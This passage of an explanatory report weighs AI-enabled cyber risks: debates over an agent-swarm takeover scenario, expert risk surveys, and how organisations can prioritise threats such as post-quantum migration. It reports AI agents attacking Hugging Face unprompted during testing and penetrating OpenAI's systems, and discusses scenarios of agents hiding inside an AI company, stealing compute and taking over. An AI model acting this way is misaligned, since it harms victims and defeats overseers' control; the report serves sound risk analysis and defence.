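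Johnson raises this objection to a claim by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, that a model could copy itself to thousands of computers and become impossible to unplug. Amodei's scenario doesn't necessarily require a model to copy itself, because a hijacked camera in a botnet runs a small, ordinary program and can take commands from an AI in a distant data centre. In July, the agents attacked Hugging Face while their models stayed on OpenAI's computers.

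One weakness of that arrangement is that the company that owns the computers can switch the agents off. Rob T. Lee of SANS calls the need for computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", since even people who run open-weight models have to pay for computing power.

The cost of running a swarm of agents depends heavily on the model. Suppose each agent used as much computing every day as one full-length run on an AISI range. At $85 a run, the price for a closed Claude model, 10,000 agents would cost $850,000 a day, or about $155 million over six months. At $1.19 a run, the price for a cheap open model, they would cost $11,900 a day, or about $2.2 million over six months. A successful criminal group could afford $2.2 million but probably not $155 million, although the cheaper agents might achieve much less.

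An uncontrolled swarm of AI agents might try to avoid paying for computing power by using stolen access keys or victims' cloud computers, as criminals already do to run AI. Each victim would have a reason to investigate a large bill, so the swarm would have to keep finding new victims.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes a scenario that avoids Tait's objection because the agents stay in the data centre. Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack but writes in a personal capacity, expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then draw newer models into it as the company hands more of its work to AI. She thinks this could plausibly end in a takeover, first of the company and later of governments that depend on its systems.

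The July agents reached deep into OpenAI's systems, so the first step is no longer purely hypothetical. The later steps have much less evidence behind them, and they require the company to miss what is happening for a long time while its newer models join in. Cotra points out that the July agents were not trying very hard to hide from people and might have been more successful if they had tried harder.

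### Would defenders fail to respond?

Martin also objects that Amodei's scenario "assumes no monitoring". Internet providers, security companies and governments would be looking for a botnet that large, and many would be using AI to do it. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, says that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though these controls may make the agents slower or less capable.

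Defenders' record over the summer was mixed. Hugging Face stopped the agents about two days after their main attack began. OpenAI took much longer to understand what its agents were doing, even though it had more information. Two of the first three organisations that Claude entered never noticed. A swarm that attacked thousands of organisations would meet some defenders like Hugging Face, which could warn the rest. But many small organisations might not hear the warning or have anyone to act on it.

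A hospital can isolate its machines and limit its own agents without deciding whether Amodei is right, but these measures would not stop a swarm from damaging a supplier the hospital depends on.

### Facts, words and uncertainty

Better measurements could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could test how long agents keep control of a simulated network when defenders are trying to remove them, whether cheap models can direct a large attack, and whether agents with their normal safeguards still follow one another into misconduct. Sabin notes that Amodei appeared to be extrapolating from the behavior of agents after OpenAI had turned off their safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests or actions. If agents with full safeguards almost never attack, even in large groups, his warning will apply mainly to testing laboratories and to people who remove safeguards on purpose.

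The dispute is also partly about what "take over" means in practice, which Dhamani says is the more useful question. Infecting several million cameras, stopping a few major suppliers for a week and controlling every network on earth are very different events. Martin's objections are strongest against the idea of controlling every network. Madduluri's claim that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage requires only something like the supplier stoppage, so someone could accept both views.

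The two sides would probably still disagree about how to treat what remains unknown. Martin wants a mechanism before he will call a warning credible. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, says people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how those plots would become real. Amodei thinks waiting for a full account is dangerous because AI may improve faster than people can learn to control it.

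The four requirements are not independent. A breakthrough that made agents much better at entering systems might also help them keep control, find computing power and outpace defenders. The number of requirements therefore favours the sceptics less than it seems to. If each had, for illustration, a 30 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be less than 1 per cent with independent requirements, but 30 per cent with requirements that always succeeded or failed together. Two people could agree about each requirement and still disagree widely about the whole scenario.

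Overstating or understating the risk could also do harm. Guerrero-Saade worries that talk of doom distracts businesses from strengthening their systems now. Cotra worries that the next swarm may hide better, so that people never get another warning as clear as July's. Before the investigation, she had wrongly assumed both that a few agents had escaped separately and that they were trying to steal answers. Since a specialist in AI risk misjudged an attack that had already happened, forecasts of the next one, including Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months, deserve wide margins of error.

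## How likely and how severe do experts think each kind of harm is?

Amodei's warning is one person's judgement, but hundreds of people have answered related questions in several recent surveys. Experts tend to rate AI-enabled attacks among the worst dangers of the next few years, and to expect other harms from AI to grow over longer periods. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 range from about one in five to one in 10,000, partly because the surveys define "catastrophe" differently.

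*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from biased decisions to AI that pursues its own goals.

### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, panel members see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to the most famous person on the panel, and repetition lets them correct misunderstandings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

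For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The table shows three of the ten kinds of harm on the scale. The others include damage to the environment, democracy and privacy.

| Level | People | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
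| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | A nationwide internet blackout |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Several countries without power |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate an event's severity by whichever kind of harm reached the highest level. An event that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

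The researchers also calculated an average severity for each risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which an expert assigns 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

This average is different from an expected loss. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3. A risk with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 75 per cent chance of negligible harm scores 2, although its expected financial loss could be $25 billion or more, compared with at most $100 million for the first risk. For readers who care most about disasters, the chance of catastrophe is more useful than the average.

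### Which harms the experts rated worst

Experts made each estimate twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under each scenario.

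| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. It includes malicious software and autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the 21.0 per cent is an estimate for all of these, not just cyberattacks. An expert who thought a cyber catastrophe very unlikely could still have given a high figure because of biological weapons.

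"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can, for example, deceive people, hack computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. It overlaps heavily with the weapons category, and the half-point difference between their figures is not meaningful because the margin of error on the weapons figure alone runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent.

Misalignment is a little lower, at about 17 per cent. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with a history, such as cybercrime. The average doesn't show this disagreement, since a panel could average 17 per cent whether everyone said 17 or some people said 2 and others said 50.

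Power centralisation means that a few companies, governments or other groups gain wealth and control through AI. The severity scale covers more than deaths and money, so a worldwide collapse of democracy would also count as catastrophic. Experts expected ordinary protections to help less with this risk than with misalignment. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which technical fixes can't easily change.

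Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks were nine percentage points lower with pragmatic mitigations. But Saeri and colleagues described these measures only briefly, so one expert might have imagined better patching while another imagined an international treaty. The experts also did not assess whether any particular measure would work. One noticed that the answers seemed to shift by about five points between scenarios and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

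In the business-as-usual scenario, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Doing so would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, even if each of the 18 risks had only a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^18). The categories also overlap, so a single AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under two of them.

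### Why overreliance came both eighth and twentieth

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth, but ranked twentieth by average severity. This gap matters for long-term risk because overreliance is one of the categories closest to harms such as hospital staff forgetting how to work without AI.

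Part of the gap could arise because different people answered the two questions. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 111 claimed expertise in overreliance, but every expert could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may come to mind more easily. For example, a nuclear weapons specialist might have no view on overreliance research but see her students using chatbots every day.

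Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity scale may also leave out much of what worried people. It has no category for lost skill or judgement. For example, a screening unit's radiologists could lose the ability to read scans unaided without anyone being injured, and the unit might even save money. The loss would appear on the scale only if the AI failed and patients suffered.

The five-year limit applied to both questions, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but people may have interpreted it differently for each one. Estimating severity means counting damage done by 2030, whereas people choosing a concern can include a process that starts now and becomes hard to stop. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another chose the related risk of losing human agency partly because the best chances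 to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within five years.

The difference between ranking eighth and twentieth may also be smaller than it sounds. The five highest average severities were between 3.44 and 3.49, and many of the rest were close to "substantial", so a small change in score could move a risk several places.

The missing category and the slow build-up of harm seem the most convincing explanations, since some experts gave similar reasons in their comments, but the researchers did not test any of the explanations. A follow-up study could ask the same people to rate overreliance over five, ten and twenty years, on a scale that includes lost skills.

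Even then, the category would be a poor match for dependence in critical infrastructure. Its definition is mostly about individual users who trust AI too much or become emotionally attached to it. Other categories cover delegating important decisions to AI (loss of human agency), unreliable performance, and cascading failures among AI agents ("multi-agent risks"). The study also grouped utilities with shops and transport when rating industries' vulnerability, so the result is weak evidence about water companies in particular. Hospitals fit the study's groupings better, and experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance.

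### What counts as a catastrophe?

A cyberattack could be catastrophic on the Delphi scale without killing anyone. The botnet in Amodei's warning would easily qualify, because it would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single attack on a widely used software supplier might also qualify if it stopped work at enough businesses for long enough.

Experts may also have disagreed about whether to add many smaller losses together. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceeded a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently after dividing $100 billion by the five years of the study. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses over five years would total about $105 billion. Much of that crime may not involve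 AI, but an expert who added up losses would reach the threshold far sooner than one who imagined a single enormous attack.

A reader of the researchers' summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, raised the related objection that experts may associate AI with dangers that would exist anyway, because AI is becoming part of almost everything. The survey asked how likely each AI risk was to cause harm, not how much AI would add to the harm people would suffer without it. The objection seems stronger for cyberattacks and inequality, which long predate AI, than for misalignment, which can't occur without it.

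The choice of experts could also push the numbers up. Some nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people invited by the researchers or through colleagues completed the survey. People worried about AI may have been more willing to complete it. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and people often study a danger because they think it is serious.

Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. It compares two groups' answers to similar questions about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and about 50 per cent among people surveyed at Harvard before a public event on the subject. The questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart, but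 the Harvard group had also chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk.

### Why forecasting tournaments give much lower numbers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition held between June and October 2022, had 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent across this tournament and a later exercise.

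The Delphi study's figure of 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 to 2,100 times as high as the tournament's figures. But the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study, and the tournament didn't count financial losses.

Suppose the Delphi figure referred only to deaths, and a disaster ten times as deadly were a tenth as likely. Raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million would then divide the probability by 800, from 21 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, within the tournament range. If a disaster ten times as deadly were instead about a third as likely, the probability would fall to about 0.7 per cent, above the range. Nobody knows the true relationship, but a difference in definitions could plausibly explain a very large gap.

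A more direct test comes from a survey that asked one group about both a lower and a higher threshold of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, ran it between 19 May and 10 June 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group it surveys repeatedly. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Experts also estimated the chance, by 2030, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They put it at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid.

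The institute reports a one-in-four chance of the smaller event by 2031, but doesn't make clear whether this is conditional on such an event happening before 2050. If it is, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16 per cent (0.62 × 0.25). The panel therefore thought the smaller event was between 16 and 310 times as likely as the larger one. Dividing the Delphi figure by those factors gives between 0.07 and 1.3 per cent, which overlaps with the tournament range.

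The comparison is rough because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Even so, different definitions could explain most of the gap, and perhaps all of it at the upper end of the tournament range. They probably can't explain a 2,100-fold difference on their own.

Estimates differ partly because researchers combine answers in different ways. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise considerably. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. The dates also matter, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared.

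People can disagree widely even when they use the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an exercise with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

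The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, which gives little reason to favor either group's long-term forecasts. Accuracy about events three years away is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

### How the answers change with time

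The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* gives a rough comparison of short-term and long-term severity, based on a survey in which more than 1,300 people rated 33 global risks, including war and extreme weather. "Cyber insecurity" ranked sixth over the next two years and eighth over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

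People may still expect cyberattacks to become more harmful even though cyber insecurity falls two places, because a risk drops in the ranking when others get worse faster. AI's rise in the ranking is too large to dismiss in the same way, and it suggests that a survey limited to the near future would miss much of what worries people about AI. But one respondent could take "adverse outcomes" to mean lost jobs, while another could take it to mean loss of control over AI.

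The World Economic Forum also asked which risks concerned people most for 2026. AI came eighth and cyber insecurity ninth, although AI ranked only 30th over two years. The rankings probably differ because people selected a risk for 2026 but rated every risk over two years. AI came eighth with only 4 per cent of selections. As with overreliance in the Delphi study, a minority can be strongly concerned about a risk that doesn't get a high average rating.

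The table shows the median probability, over several periods, that experts on the institute's 2026 panel gave to AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, the panel placed 90% of this century's risk after 2030, so a survey with a five-year horizon would miss most of it.

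The panel's forecasts for cybercrime are less dramatic. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Both figures are more than double the 2025 level. Many panel members expected deception through deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the growth, so the forecast is more about fraud than attacks on hospitals or power grids.

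When asked what might cause the smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The Delphi study had no separate category for infrastructure errors, but experts in this survey could directly name concerns such as a flawed model used in a hundred control rooms.

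All of these surveys closed at least a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so their results don't reflect it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI benchmark scores had already risen faster than most of its panel expected. This is a reason to be careful with the older, lower estimates, although faster progress on coding tests doesn't translate directly into a higher chance of disaster.

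### Do security professionals and AI researchers give different answers?

No published survey seems to have asked security professionals and AI researchers, as separate groups, the same questions about these risks. The Delphi study comes closest, since 84 of its experts said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks and 125 said they knew about misalignment. But the two groups could overlap, and some of the 84 may know about autonomous weapons but have no experience defending computer networks.

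GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes a smaller survey that did include cybersecurity experts. This 2025 pilot asked them and a group of forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The survey and GovAI's own model suggest that data-damaging worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra losses each year if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the powerful exploits needed.

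The GovAI figure is well below the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold, but the two studies asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show that security experts are less worried than AI researchers. GovAI asked about one kind of attack and assumed that attackers already had a particular ability, while the Delphi experts had to consider many kinds of weapon and estimate how AI might develop.

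Some evidence suggests that experts' professional background affects their forecasts less for cyber risks than for extinction. In an online discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute writes that superforecasters and specialists have so far tended to agree fairly well about AI's effect on biological and cyber risks. He relied partly on research that the institute had not yet published, and superforecasters are not security professionals. A survey could have both professions estimate the probability of a $100 billion cyberattack, a week-long failure of hospital AI and a permanent loss of control, each by 2030 and by 2050. Their answers would show whether they disagree about the probabilities or mainly about which risks deserve their time.

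## How can an organisation weigh attacks it faces now against risks that may come later?

A hospital can't wait for experts to agree on probabilities before it sets next year's budget. Money it spends on stopping ransomware attacks isn't available for maintaining its radiologists' skills. To decide how to spend the money, it can compare the average loss from each danger, how well it could recover, and how long it would need to prepare.

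### Expected loss

Suppose that a country has a 90 per cent chance each year of losing $10 billion to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion because the AI in its banks, hospitals and utilities fails all at once. These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below. The expected losses are:

0.90 × $10 billion = $9 billion a year

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

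The rare failure looks slightly worse. But the government can check the 90 per cent estimate against previous years, and it has no such record for the 1 per cent estimate. If the true chance of the rare failure is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $50 billion.

The government doesn't need an exact probability to rank the two dangers. Their expected losses are equal when the chance of the rare failure is 0.9 per cent, so it only has to decide whether the true figure is higher or lower. That depends almost entirely on how seriously it takes the highest of the three guesses, which are 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent. If it weights them equally, the average is about 2 per cent and the expected loss from the rare failure is about $20 billion, twice what the middle guess implies, so the rare failure comes first. If it dismisses the 5 per cent as absurd and averages the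 other two, the expected loss is $5.5 billion and cyberattacks come first.

Spending on the smaller danger can sometimes prevent more loss. Suppose that $100 million spent on patching would cut the chance of the cyber loss from 90 to 80 per cent, saving an expected $1 billion a year. The same sum spent on training people to work without AI might cut the chance of the rare failure from 1 to 0.95 per cent, saving an expected $500 million. Patching is then the better use of the money, at least until the easy repairs run out.

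The date of a loss matters too. Economists usually discount future losses, because money set aside now can earn interest until it is needed. At 5 per cent a year, $1 trillion lost in 30 years counts as about $231 billion today. Discounting is reasonable for money but harder to defend for lives, since few people would say that a death in 2056 matters less than a quarter as much as a death now.

### Recoverability

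Two risks can have the same expected loss and still deserve different treatment. Suppose a hospital group with $50 million in reserve has a 50 per cent chance each year of a cyberattack that costs $2 million, and a 0.5 per cent chance of an AI failure that costs $200 million. Each has an expected loss of $1 million a year. The group can afford the cyberattacks, which would cost it about $20 million over twenty years. A single AI failure would bankrupt it, so it could not earn the money back in later years. The chance of at least one such failure in twenty years is about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.995^20).

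The group might therefore sensibly pay $1.5 million a year to eliminate the risk of bankruptcy, although it would be too much to pay to prevent the cyberattacks. People buy insurance for the same reason. But insurance works badly against correlated failures, because an insurer that covers a hundred hospitals that use the same faulty model would receive all their claims at once.

How long recovery takes also matters. Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security* points out that an organisation can dismiss a corrupt insider, remove malicious software or patch a bug once it finds them. Encryption takes many years to replace, so there is no quick repair if it fails before a replacement is ready.

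Some present attacks do permanent harm, though. A hospital can't take back stolen patient records, while a water company whose AI fails may recover in a day if its staff can still run the pumps by hand. Avoiding AI can also do permanent harm. Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers with AI, and a hospital that waits ten years for certainty can't go back and treat the women whose cancers it missed.

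### Lead time and Mosca's inequality

Some preparations take so long that an organisation has to start well before the danger arrives. Cryptographers have a simple rule for such cases, which comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) warned that large quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, would break it. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists.

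Mosca's inequality is:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, the organisation is already late.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, new encryption will take five years to install, and the old encryption will last twelve. The hospital is late, because 10 + 5 > 12. Records it sends under the old encryption in year five must stay secret until year 15, but spies will be able to read them from year 12. Everything the hospital sends between year two and year five will become readable while still sensitive. To prevent this, it would have had to start three years ago.

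How long data must stay secret and how quickly systems can switch both vary widely. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that payment-card data must stay secret for roughly five to ten years, but health records for the patient's whole life. It estimates that cloud services for payments could switch within two years, whereas operational technology often stays in use for ten to twenty years or more.

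Nobody knows z, so an organisation has to work with probabilities or scenarios. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 26 experts put the chance of a powerful enough quantum computer at 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within 15. In the hospital example, x + y is 15, so those estimates imply a 51 to 70 per cent chance that the hospital is already late. *GAUGE* (2026) treats Mosca's inequality as the special case in which the date is known. When it isn't, the best policy is to switch once the probability passes a threshold that depends partly on the cost of switching and how long the data must stay secret.

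An organisation that distrusts such estimates can repeat the calculation for several dates, as *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) does with 5, 10 and 15 years. The hospital would be ten years late if the encryption lasted 5 years, five years late if it lasted 10, and just in time if it lasted 15.

The same reasoning works for an AI system that has become essential. A screening unit has to read its scans within days, so there is no long period of secrecy to add and x is close to zero. The unit is late if y > z, meaning that replacing the AI would take longer than the time left before the unit has to manage without it. Suppose it would take six years to train enough radiologists, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the supplier closes or a serious flaw forces the unit to stop using the AI. Even if the unit starts training people today, there is a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^6) that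 it will lose the AI before it has enough radiologists.

Lock-in makes this worse because y, the time needed to replace the AI, grows. Suppose another unit could replace its AI in two years and will lose it in eight. If each year of lost practice adds six months to the work, the unit must start within four years rather than six, because by then the replacement will take four years and the unit will lose the AI in four years.

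### The discoveries of late 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, but did not publicly name the affected systems and are keeping their methods secret.

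Three days earlier the NSA (2026), the American agency that breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, had told the owners of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for this encryption. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the faster switch.

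Yet Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other government bodies also said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An organisation may still need to act quickly when the danger is years away. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. It also warns that some security features built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A water company that buys a pump controller with such features this month could be stuck with weak encryption until it replaces the controller.

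The discoveries also matter for z, because an AI model could find a mathematical short cut that breaks the old encryption without a quantum computer. Surveys about quantum computers don't measure the chance of that.

The table compares the dates that several organisations have set for switching to quantum-resistant encryption. The dates for important federal systems come from a June executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The dates for national security systems come from an October announcement by the NSA, and Google's date comes from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

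| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| New commercial products for US national security systems | Must support the new encryption from 2027 |
| Older national security systems that can't support it | Phased out by 2030 |
| Other important US federal systems | End of 2030 for exchanging keys, end of 2031 for digital signatures |
| Google | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, previously several years away |

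The two AI companies' new date suggests that y is partly a matter of choice. They now plan to finish within about seven months, and to move their critical systems sooner. But they are wealthy young companies that write much of their own software, and a hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner can't move as quickly. Moving faster helps even an organisation that is already late, because spies then have fewer messages to record.

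Rushing also has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) calls panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades" and complains that the government won't reveal which encryption is weak. Without that information, an organisation can't easily tell which of its systems to replace first. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up. According to Otto, he advised most others to improve their general security and take "a measured approach" to switching encryption.

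The new encryption may not last for ever either. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate results that left it "somewhat less confident" that the mathematics behind two of the new standards would hold up in the long term. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), responded that it remained confident in them. A hospital that takes five years to change its encryption could then have to start again. For this reason, Otto's article treats the ability to replace encryption quickly as at least as important as its strength.

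### Putting both dangers on one list

Mosca's inequality can show that a hospital is late, but not whether new encryption is more urgent than this month's patches. Health records must stay secret for so long that the answer is nearly always "late". Shaw suggests measuring both dangers by what another year of delay would cost:

cost of delaying a security repair = yearly chance of a break-in × loss if it happens

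cost of delaying new encryption = value of the new data sent each year × share that spies can record × chance that they can read it while it matters

Suppose a break-in would cost a hospital $10 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. If a repair would prevent it, delaying the repair costs $500,000 a year on average. Suppose also that the hospital sends new data worth $1 million each year, that spies can record 90 per cent of it, and that there is a 50 per cent chance they will read it in time. The 50 per cent figure excludes data that an ordinary thief would probably steal first, because the hospital can't lose the same secret twice. Delaying new encryption then costs $450,000 a year on average.

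The two jobs look almost equally urgent, but the repair takes a month and the new encryption takes two years. If one team has to do both, it should start with the job that has the higher cost of delay per month of work. If the team starts with the repair, the total expected loss by the time both jobs are finished is about $980,000, compared with $1.94 million if it starts with the encryption. The team should start with the encryption only if delaying it would cost at least $12 million a year.

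This is a good argument for fixing quick things first, as the security consultant does. But new quick jobs keep arriving, and a team that always chooses the shortest one may never start the two-year job. The hospital may have to assign that job to somebody and protect that person's time. It may also have to protect time for keeping up skills for working without AI, since this is rarely the most urgent task in any week.

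Shaw tried the method on four publicly available systems. In software for national identity schemes, data sent from enrolment centres moved from sixth to first in the ranking once the method counted later decryption. Shaw estimated that another year of delay would cost about $10,000 through ordinary attacks and $801,000 through later decryption. In banking software, where records matter for only 5 to 15 years, the ranking didn't change. All the inputs are Shaw's assumptions from public documents, and there is no record of real losses to check them against, so these figures are only illustrations.

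The value of an organisation's data and the amount of new data it produces each year accounted for 73 to 91 per cent of the uncertainty about losses from later decryption, while the arrival date of a quantum computer accounted for only 3 to 17 per cent. If this finding holds for real organisations, they can learn a lot by studying their own data without waiting for experts to agree about a date. A hospital could similarly measure how long its staff would need to return to working without AI, even if nobody can predict when the AI will fail.

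### How security chiefs, AI companies and standards bodies plan

Security chiefs have several timetables to follow at once. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months". According to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, they told boards to ensure their protections would work during a real incident and to reassess old trade-offs. The official dates for encryption run from 2027 to 2031. Loss of skill through reliance on AI usually has no official date, so a security chief who deals with the nearest deadline first could keep putting off work on it.

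AI companies mostly plan around what a model can do, so they do not have to agree on how likely a disaster is. They set thresholds for dangerous abilities and decide in advance which safeguards each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and concentrates on harms that would be too sudden or too lasting to repair. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development.

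In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

The 2025 framework was less definite about loss of control. It set thresholds for hacking and for AI that improves itself, but listed evading safeguards and self-copying as areas for further research. This is probably partly because testers can measure hacking by giving a model something to hack, while its willingness to undermine its developers is much harder to measure. Hacking and loss of control are also difficult to separate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so.

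Standards bodies give more general advice. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends ranking risks by likelihood multiplied by impact, then dividing effort in proportion to the expected harm. A hospital that applied this too literally could spend heavily on guarding against misaligned frontier models, which it can do almost nothing about. NIST's framework for AI risk notes that organisations have to triage because their resources are limited. If severe harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, it advises them to safely stop developing or using the system until they can manage the risks.

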